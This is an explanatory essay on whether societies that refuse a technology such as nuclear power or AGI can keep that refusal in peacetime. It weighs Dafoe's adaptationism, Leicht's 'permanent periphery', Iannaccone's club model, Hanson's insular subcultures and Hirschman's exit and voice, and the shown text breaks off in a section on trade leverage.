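# How societies that forgo technologies can be worn down in peacetime by trade, emigration and cultural attraction

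## What restraint and absorption mean

Technological restraint is a lasting choice by a society not to develop or use a technology that it could have. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, Germany decided in 2011 to shut down its reactors, and the Amish, a Christian people of rural North America, choose which machines their members may own. A restraining society (the state, bloc or community that makes such a choice) usually has neighbours that make the opposite choice, and these adopting societies may grow richer or stronger as a result. The restraint can end in war, if a better-armed neighbour invades, or in peacetime, if over some decades the restraining society comes to depend on its neighbours' goods, its trained people move away and its young come to prefer life in the neighbouring societies. Scholars have long studied parts of this peacetime process in work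 on emigration, trade and small states. That work is newly relevant with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, because a country that declined AGI would live beside countries that had it.

### Refusing a technology and lacking it

Restraint means holding back from a technology one could have adopted, so a country that has no reactors because it cannot pay for them is not practising it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by a group that works on the future of AI, draws a similar line by focusing on situations in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology and still held back. AI Impacts' companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the value that some countries gave up by resisting nuclear power at one to ten billion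 dollars a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they indicate that the countries gave something up by refusing, and without such a loss they would be under no pressure to change course.

The group's test is narrower than the definition of restraint in one respect. It counts only cases motivated by concerns other than direct harm to the actor, such as risks to distant people or ethical scruples. A community that rejects a machine for fear of harm to its own families would fail the test, but it still practises restraint, because trade and emigration affect a refusal whatever the reason for it.

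Most countries without the most advanced AI did not choose to forgo it. Anton Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that most countries will never have frontier AI, the most capable systems of their day, and that they are the ones who should worry. What happens to them is useful evidence about living beside the owners of a powerful technology. It is weaker evidence about whether restraint can last, because these countries never chose to go without. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as a government that cannot afford a technology and presents going without it as a principle. Whether that is restraint will become clear when the price falls and the government can afford to buy it.

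Prices do tend to fall, and designs spread. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors to others by sale, copying or theft. States rely overwhelmingly on inventions made abroad, according to *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), a study of why governments take up new technology. The forum essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules that prevent an invention are therefore much easier to keep than rules that prevent its spread. Inventing something takes an educated population, capital and the prospect of profit, among much else, whereas copying it is far easier once the designs and skills exist and the benefits are plain. A society that forgoes a technology its neighbours have adopted has the harder task, because the technology already exists and the society must keep refusing it every year.

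The word "lasting" also matters in the definition, because much of the current argument about AI concerns delay. Slow emigration and the tastes of the next generation pose little threat to a pause of a few years, but a serious threat to a refusal meant to be permanent. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that states abandoned or never built, treats delay and restraint as separate strategies, with restraint the stronger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses "capability restraint" to mean holding back AI development where safety requires it, and mainly argues that societies should be able to slow or stop that development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word differently, to mean that a country with powerful AI, in this case the United States, refrains from using it to threaten other nations. A country could show that kind of restraint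 while building the most advanced AI in the world.

### Communities, states and blocs

Restraining societies differ most in what they control. A community inside a larger state, its host state, has no border, customs service or currency of its own. The host state supplies its defence and roads, and a member who wants to leave may only have to move to the next town. The community does control upbringing and membership, so the key figure is its retention rate, the share of children raised there who stay as adults.

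A single state can do much more. It can stop goods at the border, refuse visas and tax what leaves, and Tokugawa Japan and Bhutan both used such means to manage contact with foreigners. But a small state is still vulnerable. The economist Albert Hirschman (1978) pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that a large country can often absorb people and capital from a small one rather easily, while the same outflow may be a critical loss for the small country.

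A large bloc of states escapes some of this. It has a big internal market, it can make most of what it needs, and an ambitious engineer can find a career without leaving it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent and market to keep real technological agency. The paper concerns countries that want AI of their own, but size would help a bloc of refusers in the same way. The bloc's particular problem is that each member government can be tempted to break ranks and collect the gains alone.

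### Absorption and relative decline

Absorption is the loss of restraint through peaceful contact. It takes three forms. The plainest is policy reversal, in which a parliament or a council of elders repeals the rule on a date that historians can identify. The second is dependence, which can make a policy ineffective even if nobody repeals it. A country might close its reactors and then buy its neighbour's nuclear electricity, or forbid the development of AI while using foreign AI services to keep its accounts and read its X-rays. The law stands, but the country relies on the technology anyway, on terms that the supplier can change. The Brookings paper predicts that the countries that control the leading AI assets will increasingly shape the terms on which everyone else takes part in the global economy. The third form is the loss of the people who upheld the rule. They or their children move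 away, and the rule lapses because nobody is left to keep it.

Relative decline differs from absorption because a society that falls behind its neighbours in wealth or influence can still keep its choice to forgo a technology. The two are easy to confuse, as Tom Reed's summary of his 2026 interview with Leicht shows. It describes the worst outcome for middle powers, countries below the rank of the United States and China, as a gradual but irreversible decline that ends with their being annexed or discarded. Annexation is conquest, not absorption. A society that never wanted to join in may find being discarded quite tolerable, and its decline might go on for a century without changing its rule against the technology.

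Refusing a technology does not keep out its effects. In an interview transcript published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht says that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on all of the risk from AI and little of the benefit. A widening income gap also gives people more reason to leave, smuggle or campaign for repeal, so relative decline can cause absorption. But decline is not itself absorption. A poor society has not been absorbed, however far behind it has fallen, if its rule stands, it does without the technology in practice, and it has enough willing members to carry on.

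### Five channels

Trade is the most ordinary channel. The adopting society makes many goods more cheaply, so the restraining society buys them and lets its own producers go out of business. Over time this leads to trade dependence, a reliance on a partner's goods or markets that would be costly to replace. The restraining society could avoid this through autarky, an economy with no foreign trade, but it would have to do without everything it cannot make.

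Talent flight, or brain drain, is the emigration of skilled people. They often have the most to gain by moving, and other countries compete to admit them. With each departure, the society loses both a worker and that worker's years of training.

Capital flight is the movement of savings and firms abroad in search of higher returns or looser rules. It can happen much faster than emigration, since an owner can send money away and stay at home. Hirschman noted that the threat alone makes it more costly and difficult to carry out reforms that the rich dislike.

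Smuggling brings in the forbidden technology itself. Buyers break the rule in private, and if there are enough of them, the authorities must either enforce it harshly or accept that many people will ignore it.

Cultural pull is the attraction of another society's way of life, goods and media. It influences what people want, so it can weaken restraint even where the border is well guarded. Hirschman thought that a dominant country may impose its scale of values on public opinion in other countries, so that people there rate its achievements above their own country's.

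### Exit and voice

Several of these channels are forms of leaving. In a 1970 book, Hirschman divided responses to discontent into exit, where people leave or take their business elsewhere, and voice, where they stay and complain in the hope of improvement. His 1978 article applied this distinction to states.

Emigration tends to weaken protest at home. The Europeans who emigrated to America before the First World War included many actual or potential socialists and reformers, and Hirschman cites a statistical study of Italy in which emigration and the socialist vote moved in opposite directions. He suggests, more speculatively, that the departures made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who remained. If the people who leave a restraining society are the ones who would have campaigned against the rule, emigration protects the rule for a while but also shrinks the population.

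Ireland and East Germany show how far emigration can wear down a society in peacetime. From 1956 to 1961, about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. The Irish had once regarded emigration as a safety valve, but they began to describe their country as bleeding to death. Ireland responded in 1958 with a national plan to attract foreign capital and build industry. Emigration dropped in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan or a weaker British economy caused the drop. East Germany was also losing people to West Germany in the 1950s, and it responded by building the Berlin Wall.

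Neither Ireland nor East Germany had given up a technology, so neither is a case of restraint, but a restraining society would have to consider the same responses. If the forgone technology is what makes the neighbour richer, closing the gap in living standards as Ireland did may mean adopting the technology, which is policy reversal. Following East Germany would mean imposing an exit restriction, which is any rule that forbids, taxes or penalises leaving or taking wealth out.

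### Why leave war out

A peaceful order is a world in which no state conquers another or uses arms to force it to change its policy. It excludes invasion, naval blockade and ultimatums backed by an army, but allows almost everything else that rich countries do to poorer ones, including imposing tariffs, refusing to sell to them, recruiting their best graduates and exporting large numbers of films to them.

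The two are seldom separate in history or in most theories. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises Allan Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism as arguing that economic and military competition constrain large-scale outcomes, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time. It also quotes MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who say that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". If a society gives way under both kinds of competition, nobody can tell which was responsible. Hirschman describes forest peoples in central Brazil and central Africa whose bands split up whenever they quarrelled. This arrangement was stable over wide areas and long periods, but these peoples proved no match for more powerful centralised societies. It would be wrong to infer from this difference in power that their way of life had lost its appeal.

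If restraint can survive in a peaceful order, a society that wants to forgo AGI needs protection from attack and perhaps little more. Otherwise, even a perfect security guarantee would only change how that society ends. Peace may also soften the other pressures. *Technological Change and the International System* argues that the level of competition among states affects how willing leaders are to promote new technology. A society that forgoes a technology might therefore fare quite differently in a peace between bitter rivals than in a peace between relaxed ones.

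### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about how strong the peaceful pressures are. Dafoe's formula allows local and temporary freedom but leaves open how large "local" may be and how long "temporary" lasts. A country of fifty million could not go unnoticed as a valley of farmers might, but it has customs officers who can restrict trade.

People also want different things. Hirschman imagined countries that each excel at something different, such as wealth, equality or staying out of wars, and whose citizens most value what their own country does best. Few would then leave. He doubted this was realistic, because these advantages often go together and one country may lead in most of them. Whether a restraining society can keep its members depends largely on whether forgoing technology gives them something that the adopting society cannot also offer.

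People also disagree about whether closing borders would preserve restraint, since it might turn a shared choice into an imposed one and lose the support that sustained it. AGI could strengthen or weaken the pressures on these societies. It might widen the gap in living standards beyond anything in the historical cases, so that trade, emigration and cultural attraction all wore restraint down faster. Or it might make emigrants less valuable to the countries that now compete for them, which would reduce emigration, one of the oldest pressures on small societies, even as the other pressures grew.

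## The case that restraint is worn away even in peace

People who hold this view can accept that nobody has to buy a new machine, because their claim is about what happens later to those who decline. The best-known version comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He set it out in his 2015 article on technological determinism, the family of theories in which technology shapes society more than society's choices shape technology.

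### Dafoe's adaptationism

Dafoe joined an old debate over technological determinism. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later sociologists, the social constructivists, replied that a close look at any invention shows only people with interests and rival ideas, and that the bicycle's design, for example, was not settled in advance. Dafoe thinks the constructivists can be right about a workshop or a town and the determinists about continents and centuries.

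In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe pointed to long trends that no one directed, such as rises in the speed of transport, the height of buildings and the energy a civilisation can harness. Such trends did not always benefit people. He thinks the turn to farming probably lowered the health and welfare of the median person for a very long time, yet farming spread across most of the world. Its spread would be hard to explain if human wishes alone decided which technologies prevail.

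His own explanation is "military-economic adaptationism", the view that military and economic competition confines societies to certain paths of development. A new technology "merely opens the door", as he put it in the interview, and many groups may ignore it. But once one group uses it to gain an advantage, competition eventually forces the others to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

A society can lose resources by force, as when a neighbour's army seizes a province, or without it, as when the province's engineers and savings move abroad. Dafoe's theory does not need to separate the two kinds of loss, but a test of whether restraint lasts in a peaceful order does.

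### Adaptation without armies

Without its military half, the theory loses its usual illustration, the opening of Japan. Commodore Perry's steam-powered warships arrived there in 1853, and their guns made the shogun's government open its ports to American ships. Some of the best statistical evidence is also weaker. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopt faster when power is spread more evenly among states. The paper's explanation is that governments fear attack or coercion by others. In a peaceful order a government has no attack to fear, and only economic coercion remains. The finding therefore gives the peaceful version of the theory modest support at most. It even suggests that a world with one dominant power would put less pressure on everyone else to keep up.

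Economic competition can destroy a firm that refuses a technology, but it does much less harm to a country that refuses one, leaving it poorer than it could have been. A weaving mill that refuses the power loom loses its customers to a mill that has one, and it closes whatever its owner believes. A country cannot close, and if its goods are too expensive, its wages or currency fall until foreigners will buy something from it. Economists call the underlying principle comparative advantage. A country that is worse than its neighbours at making everything still gains by specialising in whatever it is least bad at.

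A growth gap can threaten a restraining society by drawing away its people and capital. If its skilled workforce and capital would each grow by 2 per cent a year with no outflow, they shrink only when more than 2 per cent leaves each year. If 1 per cent leaves, both still grow, however fast the neighbours are growing. For comparison, Ireland in the late 1950s was losing about 1.5 per cent of its population a year. A growth gap therefore produces the loss of resources that Dafoe describes only if it causes an outflow larger than what the society replaces at home. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer differs for people and for money.

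### Which societies remain viable

"Anarchy as Architect" (Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) extends Dafoe's argument about the adoption of technologies to the way states organise themselves. It argues that states could in principle arrange their internal affairs in many ways, but that competition under anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, leaves only some of these arrangements viable. The technology of the day affects which ones. This happens whether or not governments understand or approve of it, because those that choose badly lose ground to those that choose well.

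The growth of the modern state shows how this might work. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states succeeded partly because they rationalised economic life, for instance by standardising weights and measures. He links this to a greater capacity to wage war, and thinks it gave such states an advantage over other forms of organisation.

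Restraint is an internal arrangement that needs inspectors and courts to enforce it and a public willing to accept lower incomes. If neighbouring states grow stronger by doing without these, the reasoning of "Anarchy as Architect" implies that competition removes restraint.

The argument depends heavily on the word "viable," which can mean either that an arrangement can survive or that a state which keeps it can hold its place among its rivals. When wars are frequent, these mean nearly the same thing, because a state that drops far enough in rank will be conquered. In a peaceful order, a state can lose rank and still survive. Portugal, whose empire once made it one of the leading powers of Europe, has long since lost that rank but is still governed from Lisbon.

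### The permanent periphery

Leicht's argument in the magazine Asterisk is the most detailed account of how the economic half might work alone. He makes the strong assumptions that AI progress will continue, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that this will radically transform the economy. He also assumes that being slightly behind will matter. The computing power needed to stay close to the leaders is becoming more expensive, and in fields such as financial trading or cyberwarfare no level of AI is good enough if a rival's is better.

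These conditions tempt a middle power to protect itself. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic gave selected buyers early access to a powerful new model, and the first list included no firm or government outside the United States. A government that sees this may decide to rely on domestic suppliers. It may also see the layoffs and turmoil in countries adopting AI and, in Leicht's account, opt out altogether, neither developing AI nor negotiating for access to it.

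Protection then spreads from one sector to much of the economy. Suppose a country keeps foreign AI out of its banks and law firms. Its manufacturers now pay more for loans and contracts than their foreign competitors do, which makes them uncompetitive, as high energy prices have done to industry in some countries. To save the manufacturers, the government must shield them too, and then the firms that buy from them.

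Meanwhile the country's exports buy less and less of what the world produces. Leicht expects it to keep some customers. Tourism and handmade goods may even rise in price, because machines cheapen nearly everything else but can do little to cheapen these (the Baumol effect). But AI will also produce cheap goods almost as good as Japanese machines or Milanese suits. Leicht reports that American industry insiders talk as if 5 per cent annual growth were the minimum. If the rest of the world grew at that rate and the protected country at 2 per cent, after twenty-five years its economy would be 64 per cent larger but less than half its former size relative to the rest of the world.

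Reopening to trade becomes harder the longer a country waits. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and then re-entered world markets with great success, but they had young populations and a lot of catching up to do, and were growing faster than the rest of the world. A protected middle power with an ageing population would be growing more slowly, so every year would widen the gap its firms would face when the barriers came down. Leicht adds that protection may look wise in its first years, because countries that adopt the technology will suffer the disruption before they enjoy most of the benefits. The protected country would therefore feel the strongest reasons to change course only when doing so had become most painful.

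He concedes that countries on the periphery would still grow, at roughly the world's pace since the industrial revolution, and could still buy technology that was months or years behind the frontier but ahead of anything available in 2026. He also allows that the arrangement "might be internally stable". Near the end of the essay, though, he writes that there is no stable equilibrium outside the centre. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless the first is about a country's life at home and the second about its rank in the world.

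His main target is a country that wants AI and builds a second-rate version behind trade barriers. A country that has renounced the technology would suffer at least as much from spreading protection, since it would have no domestic substitute at all. The difficulty of re-entry traps a country that wants AI, but it makes restraint more durable in one determined to stay out, because a painful return gives the government one more reason to leave the rule alone.

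### The argument in full

With the parts assembled, the case runs as follows. The brackets give the channel on which each premise rests.

1. The forgone technology makes adopting societies richer than the restraining society, and the gap keeps widening. (This depends on the technology and not on any channel.)
2. The restraining society stays in contact with them, because autarky would cost it even more. (Trade)
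3. Contact draws people and wealth out faster than the society can replace them. (Talent flight and capital flight)
4. Contact brings the society to rely on the technology, either through foreign goods and services or through illegal use at home. (Trade and smuggling)
5. Contact leads enough members to prefer the adopting society's way of life. (Cultural pull)
6. Barriers and subsidies cannot prevent these losses for long, because they make the society poorer and so add to them. (All five channels, since each must get past the barriers or make them too costly)
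7. The losses accumulate until the society no longer has its choice: its people have gone, the rule has become empty, or the government has repealed it.
8. Restraint therefore ends even if nobody attacks.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 are alternatives, which gives the argument much of its force. Any one of the processes they describe may be enough to end restraint, so a defender of restraint has to stop all three. A society might keep its engineers at home and still come to run its hospitals on foreign AI, or it might avoid both emigration and dependence and still find that its teenagers want what they see on their screens. If the technology is AGI, premise 1 could also hold to an unprecedented degree, up to the point where the adopting societies outgrow everyone else.

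Leicht's account of spreading protection makes Premise 6 seem more certain than it is. He points out that attempts to cut a country off from the outside world have seldom lasted, and cites Latin American governments that tried in the 1970s. But those governments wanted protection to make their countries richer, and could judge it a failure when it did not. A society that has accepted lower growth for the sake of something else would not judge protection a failure on those grounds.

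### From relative decline to loss of the choice

Premise 7 is the weakest step, because relative decline does not by itself take away a society's choice. Leicht's story ends in "global irrelevance", which describes how others see a country. The country's parliament would still have to vote to repeal the rule, and Leicht gives its members no clear reason to do so while their lives are improving.

The best reply for this view starts from his comparison with an eighteenth-century society that locked itself out of the industrial revolution. He imagines it discovering its mistake when its wooden warships meet steel-hulled steamships, when it learns that every foreign peasant can afford new clothes, and when it hears of penicillin. A peaceful order removes the threat from the warships, and a contented people might not mind going without the clothes. But parents of a child with an infected wound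 will want the medicine that exists across the border, regardless of how their country ranks against others. However prosperous they are, they will stop supporting a rule that denies it to them.

According to this reply, a society in relative decline loses the choice to forgo a technology when the adopting societies have something that people cannot decently refuse on behalf of others. The restraining society could import the medicine and keep its rule. This would work well for many discoveries, because once chemists know the formula, a factory without any AI can make the pills. It would work much less well for a service that needs the technology every time, such as diagnosis by a foreign AI system that outperforms every doctor in the country, because buying it for every patient would be absorption by dependence. The reply is therefore strong for technologies that people use continually,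 but rather weak for those whose results others can copy.

People who hold this view can also appeal to time, since the society must keep refusing and a single repeal may end the rule. If the chance of repeal were 1 per cent each year, the rule would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 13 per cent chance of lasting two. A widening gap would presumably raise the yearly chance of repeal and make the rule less likely to last. But the result depends heavily on that presumption. If the yearly chance instead began at 1 per cent and halved every twenty-five years, as children grew up with the rule and came to see it as part of who they were, the society would have about a 60 per cent chance of keeping it indefinitely.

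## The case that restraint can last, with open borders or closed ones

People who think restraint can last disagree about what sustains it. Some make the bounded-community argument that restraint survives open contact with richer neighbours if members value their way of life and the community controls who belongs and which outside influences it lets in. They deny that contact must draw people out faster than the society can replace them. Others make the closure argument that restraint lasts only where leaving is hard. They accept that people would leave if they could, but think barriers need not fail.

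### Why strict groups keep their members

Some religious groups require odd clothing or forbid ordinary pleasures, yet persist for generations beside neighbours without such rules. In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) explained their success without assuming that religious people have unusual motives. He treated religion as a club good, which members produce together and which is worth more to each of them when the others take part. Singing, for example, is better in a full church where people know the hymns. Such groups attract free-riders, who come for the singing but never help to repair the roof. A burdensome, visible rule such as wearing a plain coat separates the devoted from the rest, because members can see who follows it even though they cannot measure devotion itself.

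Suppose half of a group's members are committed and give it 10 hours a week each, and the other half are half-hearted and give it 2. Each member's benefit equals the average number of hours given, which is 6, and he leaves if his benefit falls below zero. Now the group bans cars. The ban lowers a committed member's benefit by only 2, because he seldom goes far, but it lowers a half-hearted member's by 12, because he spends most of his time in town. The half-hearted member's benefit would be below zero even if everyone else gave 10 hours, so he leaves. The average then rises to 10, and each committed member has a benefit of 8, up from 6 before the ban.

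Iannaccone concluded from his club model that perfectly rational members can gain from self-sacrifice and stigma, and he extended the model to communes, political parties and families. In the model, giving up a technology keeps out people who would dilute the group, so lifting the ban could leave committed members worse off. In the argument that restraint erodes in peacetime, the forgone technology is only a loss, so every member has some reason to leave.

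The model fits a village church better than a country. A church can carry on after losing half its members, but a country might lose most of its surgeons if its less committed citizens left, and those who stay can vote against the restrictions. Also, not every technology ban is tied to a club good. A German voter who dislikes nuclear power benefits about as much from the closed reactors whether or not her neighbours are keen on the policy.

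### Hanson's fertile and insular subcultures

In *The Insular Fertile Future*, the American economist Robin Hanson argues that the groups that prevail will have to be insular as well as fertile. Fertility has been falling for centuries, a decline that tends to accompany a society's wealth, and he thinks the mass media spread the norms behind it, including an elite culture that celebrates careers more than parenthood. If the population halved every two generations, seven billion people would take about 1,600 years to die out, but Hanson expects selection for groups that go on having children to stop the decline long before then. Many young people leave such groups today, however, so the groups will have to keep enough of their children from wanting to join the majority.

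Leaving aside converts and early deaths, a community grows if the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who stay exceeds two. With five children per woman, it grows even if half of them leave. With three, it must keep more than two-thirds to grow, and with two, it shrinks unless it keeps them all. A community with high fertility can therefore let people leave freely and still grow, even at a rate of loss that would eventually empty an ordinary rich country.

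Hanson's *Bow To Our Future Overlords* treats insularity as central to whether restraint lasts. Amish-like groups avoid cars, phones and outside schools because these bring members into contact with outsiders, and the resulting separation makes it easier to keep avoiding them. He thinks only a few groups have managed this in recent centuries. Even nations with distinct cultures that resisted foreign influence were not insular enough to keep those cultures from converging. This is discouraging for a country that forgoes a technology while remaining ordinarily open, though it offers some encouragement to a few rural communities.

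Unless full AGI arrives or someone ends ageing first, he expects a falling population to shrink the economy and bring innovation close to a halt, which would make rejecting technology less of a disadvantage. His forecast therefore doesn't cover a society that forgoes AGI while its neighbours have it. What he writes about insularity might still apply to that society, but his argument that rejecting technology will become less of a disadvantage would not.

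*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked a related forecast from Eric Kaufmann's 2010 book against about a decade of data. Most of the groups he expected to grow did badly. He had cited a projection, described as conservative, in which the number of Mormons grew by 30 per cent a decade, but the church's own count rose by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020. American evangelicals lost members, and their fertility fell. The clear exceptions were the Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Fertility alone was not enough to keep the others growing. In France, secular families began having fewer children than religious ones in the eighteenth century, but the country still ended up not very religious, because people left the faith faster than births could replace them.

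The Haredi record also shows that a community can survive while its restraint weakens. Haredi fertility in Israel held at about 6.5 children per woman through the 2010s, while the share of Haredim using the internet rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 49 per cent in 2018, and to around 66 per cent after the pandemic began. The community is flourishing by Hanson's measure even as it takes up the internet, so population growth alone is poor evidence that restraint has lasted.

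### Having enough beside a richer neighbour

A society of two million people cannot expel everyone who is lukewarm, and its birth rate may be ordinary, so the bounded-community argument has to rest on contentment. Hirschman found an early version of the argument from contentment in Rousseau, who distinguished the wish to satisfy basic needs (*amour de soi*) from pride (*amour propre*). Rousseau's savage, once he has eaten, is at peace with everyone around him. People like that would judge their lives by what they have. Leicht's protected country keeps growing slowly, so they would see themselves as getting richer, however far ahead the neighbours were.

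Even someone free of envy, though, may move abroad because she can afford a bigger house there. The argument therefore also requires that extra income adds less and less satisfaction, up to some limit. Suppose satisfaction equals 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of bare subsistence. Someone at ten times subsistence has a satisfaction of 0.9, so emigrating can never add more than 0.1, even if the neighbouring country becomes a thousand times richer. If home income doubles, the most that leaving can add falls to 0.05, and a modest attachment to home outweighs it. But economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, in which case the gain from emigrating has no limit and grows for as long as the income gap widens.

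The ceiling is plausible for clothes and cars but much less so for medicine, as Leicht's example of penicillin suggests. A society that relied on contentment to maintain its restraint would have to make sure its rule did not cut people off from such treatment.

People can be strongly attached to their home country. Hirschman suggested that small countries hold people partly through "understood complexity", the pleasure of knowing one's way around a place that baffles outsiders. When he first lived in Colombia, people would begin their explanations by telling him how odd the country was, and they clearly enjoyed explaining it. This knowledge is useless elsewhere, so emigrating means giving it up. But this attachment doesn't specifically protect restraint, since a country could adopt the technology and remain just as baffling to outsiders.

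### When leaving has to be hard

Hirschman described these ties because he thought states needed them. He argued that a state cannot exist if its citizens can leave with almost no difficulty or loss and routinely do so when dissatisfied. The closure argument applies this claim to societies that practice restraint.

When a society forgoes a technology but keeps its borders open, members who resent the rule can argue against it or leave, and if leaving is easy, many will. Engineers and doctors go first. Those who stay must then pay for the same schools and pensions with fewer high earners, so taxes rise or services get worse, and people who had been content begin to think about leaving too. The society has also lost the members best able to make the rule tolerable, perhaps by finding a substitute for the technology.

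The two arguments differ on who leaves. In Iannaccone's model it is the half-hearted, who gave the group least, while in the closure argument it is the able people the society can least spare. One person can be both, such as a half-hearted surgeon, whose departure would be welcome to a congregation but a loss to the health service.

The Israeli kibbutzim, which traditionally shared all income equally, offer some evidence that restraint can last. Like a restraining society, they asked able members to accept less than they could earn outside, although they never gave up modern technology and most of their output now comes from industry. In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Ran Abramitzky used a financial crisis of the late 1980s, which hit some kibbutzim harder than others, to study what held them together. The most productive members were the most likely to leave, but fewer people left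 the wealthier kibbutzim, which also kept a more equal division of income. Members owned no private share they could sell, and Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that a member could take his brain with him but not his house. He also noted that people born on a kibbutz had less zeal than the founders, so practical considerations mattered more to them.

Nobody stops members from leaving a kibbutz, but those who leave forfeit a lifetime's savings, which is a form of exit restriction. By 2004 only about 15 per cent of kibbutzim still practised full equal sharing, and those in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to do so than those in the other. The cost of leaving and socialist conviction both seem to have slowed the move away from equal sharing, but in most kibbutzim they did not stop it.

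Hirschman gave a reason to doubt that departures always lead to more departures. The forest bands he discussed constantly lost members to better-managed bands. He reasoned that if a losing band could never recover, all the bands would eventually have merged into one, which had not happened. He inferred that some had responded to losses by improving, although he allowed that bands may simply have worked badly above a certain size. A society that forgoes a technology might likewise treat the first departures as a warning and ease the worst burdens of doing without it before its best doctors leave.

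Closing the border creates a different problem, which also follows from exit and voice. Hirschman expected people who cannot leave to speak up instead, and he used this to explain why owners of capital in the largest countries, who have nowhere else to go, work so hard to influence opinion and policy. An engineer who resents a technology ban and cannot emigrate has the same incentive. In a country with free elections, she can campaign for repeal with many others like her. Closure therefore keeps people in but makes the ban more likely to be reversed, unless the government wins the argument or, like East Germany, silences its opponents.

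### Small groups inside a strong state

According to the protected-enclave claim, small communities that forgo technologies survive because a technologically advanced host state provides what they could not provide themselves. Its army deters invaders, its courts protect their land, and its hospitals treat illnesses that they could not treat with their own tools. In a peaceful order the army matters less, but the courts and hospitals still matter. The host state must also allow the community to be different. American law exempts the Amish from keeping their children in school until sixteen, and a reader's comment under *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* notes that some people want to end the exemption.

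Hanson concedes part of this in *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, where he expects Amish-like cultures to have trouble defending themselves and running an entire economy. He fears that the surrounding civilisation, declining but still powerful, could force its practices on them while they are few. The claim also creates a problem for his forecast, because he predicts that these communities will outgrow their hosts, and they would then lose their hosts' protection. The Haredim may be the first to face this. They could plausibly become a majority in Israel within a century, and would then have to staff the hospitals and the army that others now provide.

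A family that visits a hospital twice in a decade and lives without grid electricity every day does not seem to have given up its restraint, though a sceptic could argue that its community already has by relying on the host society's surgeons. That objection would be fair if members came to use the forbidden technology daily through hired outsiders.

### What each view predicts

| | Society with open borders | Society with closed borders | Enclave in a host state |
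|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion argument | Restraint ends as losses mount | Restraint ends later, once barriers have made the society poorer | Members drift away or the rule empties |
| Bounded-community argument | Restraint lasts if members value the life and the community controls its boundary | Restraint lasts on the same condition, and survives a peaceful reopening | Strict groups keep members even where leaving is cheap |
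| Closure argument | The able leave and restraint fails, unless loyalty or cost holds them | Restraint lasts until the border opens or opponents win repeal | Retention falls when leaving becomes cheaper |
| Protected-enclave claim | No direct prediction, but an enclave's success will not carry over | No direct prediction, for the same reason | Restraint lasts while the host tolerates and supplies the group |

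If a society keeps its rule for two centuries behind a closed border, both the bounded-community and the closure arguments can explain it. A peaceful reopening can show which is right. If most people stay and keep the rule once they can travel, the closed border was not what sustained it. If many leave, or vote the rule out within a few years, the border probably was.

Enclaves are harder to interpret, because a community can make leaving hard without a fence. The blog post *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, written in reply to Hanson, attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. Those conditions would also leave women few ways to earn a living outside. High retention might therefore reflect either contentment or the lack of any alternative. Better evidence would come from seeing what happens when leaving becomes easier, for example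 through new factory jobs nearby or more years of schooling. More young people should then leave if the closure argument is right, while the number leaving should change little if the bounded-community argument is right.

Defenders of both arguments could also explain away any evidence against them. If an open society keeps its members, a defender of closure can credit their loyalty, and if it loses them, a defender of bounded communities can conclude that they never valued its way of life. To test either argument, researchers have to measure loyalty separately from whether members stayed, for instance by how much time and money they gave to the community before leaving became easy.

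The protected-enclave claim is easier to test in principle, since governments sometimes withdraw exemptions or subsidies. If a community keeps its rule after losing them, that is evidence against the claim. But if it gives the rule up, the law may have forced it to, and we would then learn little about whether trade, emigration and the attraction of another way of life could have done the same.

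## How trade dependence becomes leverage

Even if its members don't emigrate, a society that forgoes a technology can come under pressure through the goods it buys. Governments at peace are free to refuse to sell, so a society that uses the technology could offer medicines or machinery on condition that the other repeal its rule against it. Whether this works depends on how much each side would lose without the trade.

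### Hirschman on trade and power

In the 1930s Nazi Germany drew in much of south-eastern Europe's trade. Hirschman's first book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written long before his work on exit and voice, explained why this gave Germany power over its smaller neighbours. Alacevich (2024), in *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression*, traces Hirschman's later ideas about economic development back to this wartime study of unequal power.

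The book separates two effects of trade. The supply effect is the strength a country draws from the goods themselves, such as oil and metals. A government that cares about power will stockpile them and buy from places it can rely on. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen sees the same thinking in today's efforts to make more semiconductors at home, store rare earths and move trade towards friendly countries. Stockpiles would also give a restraining society time if a supplier stopped selling.

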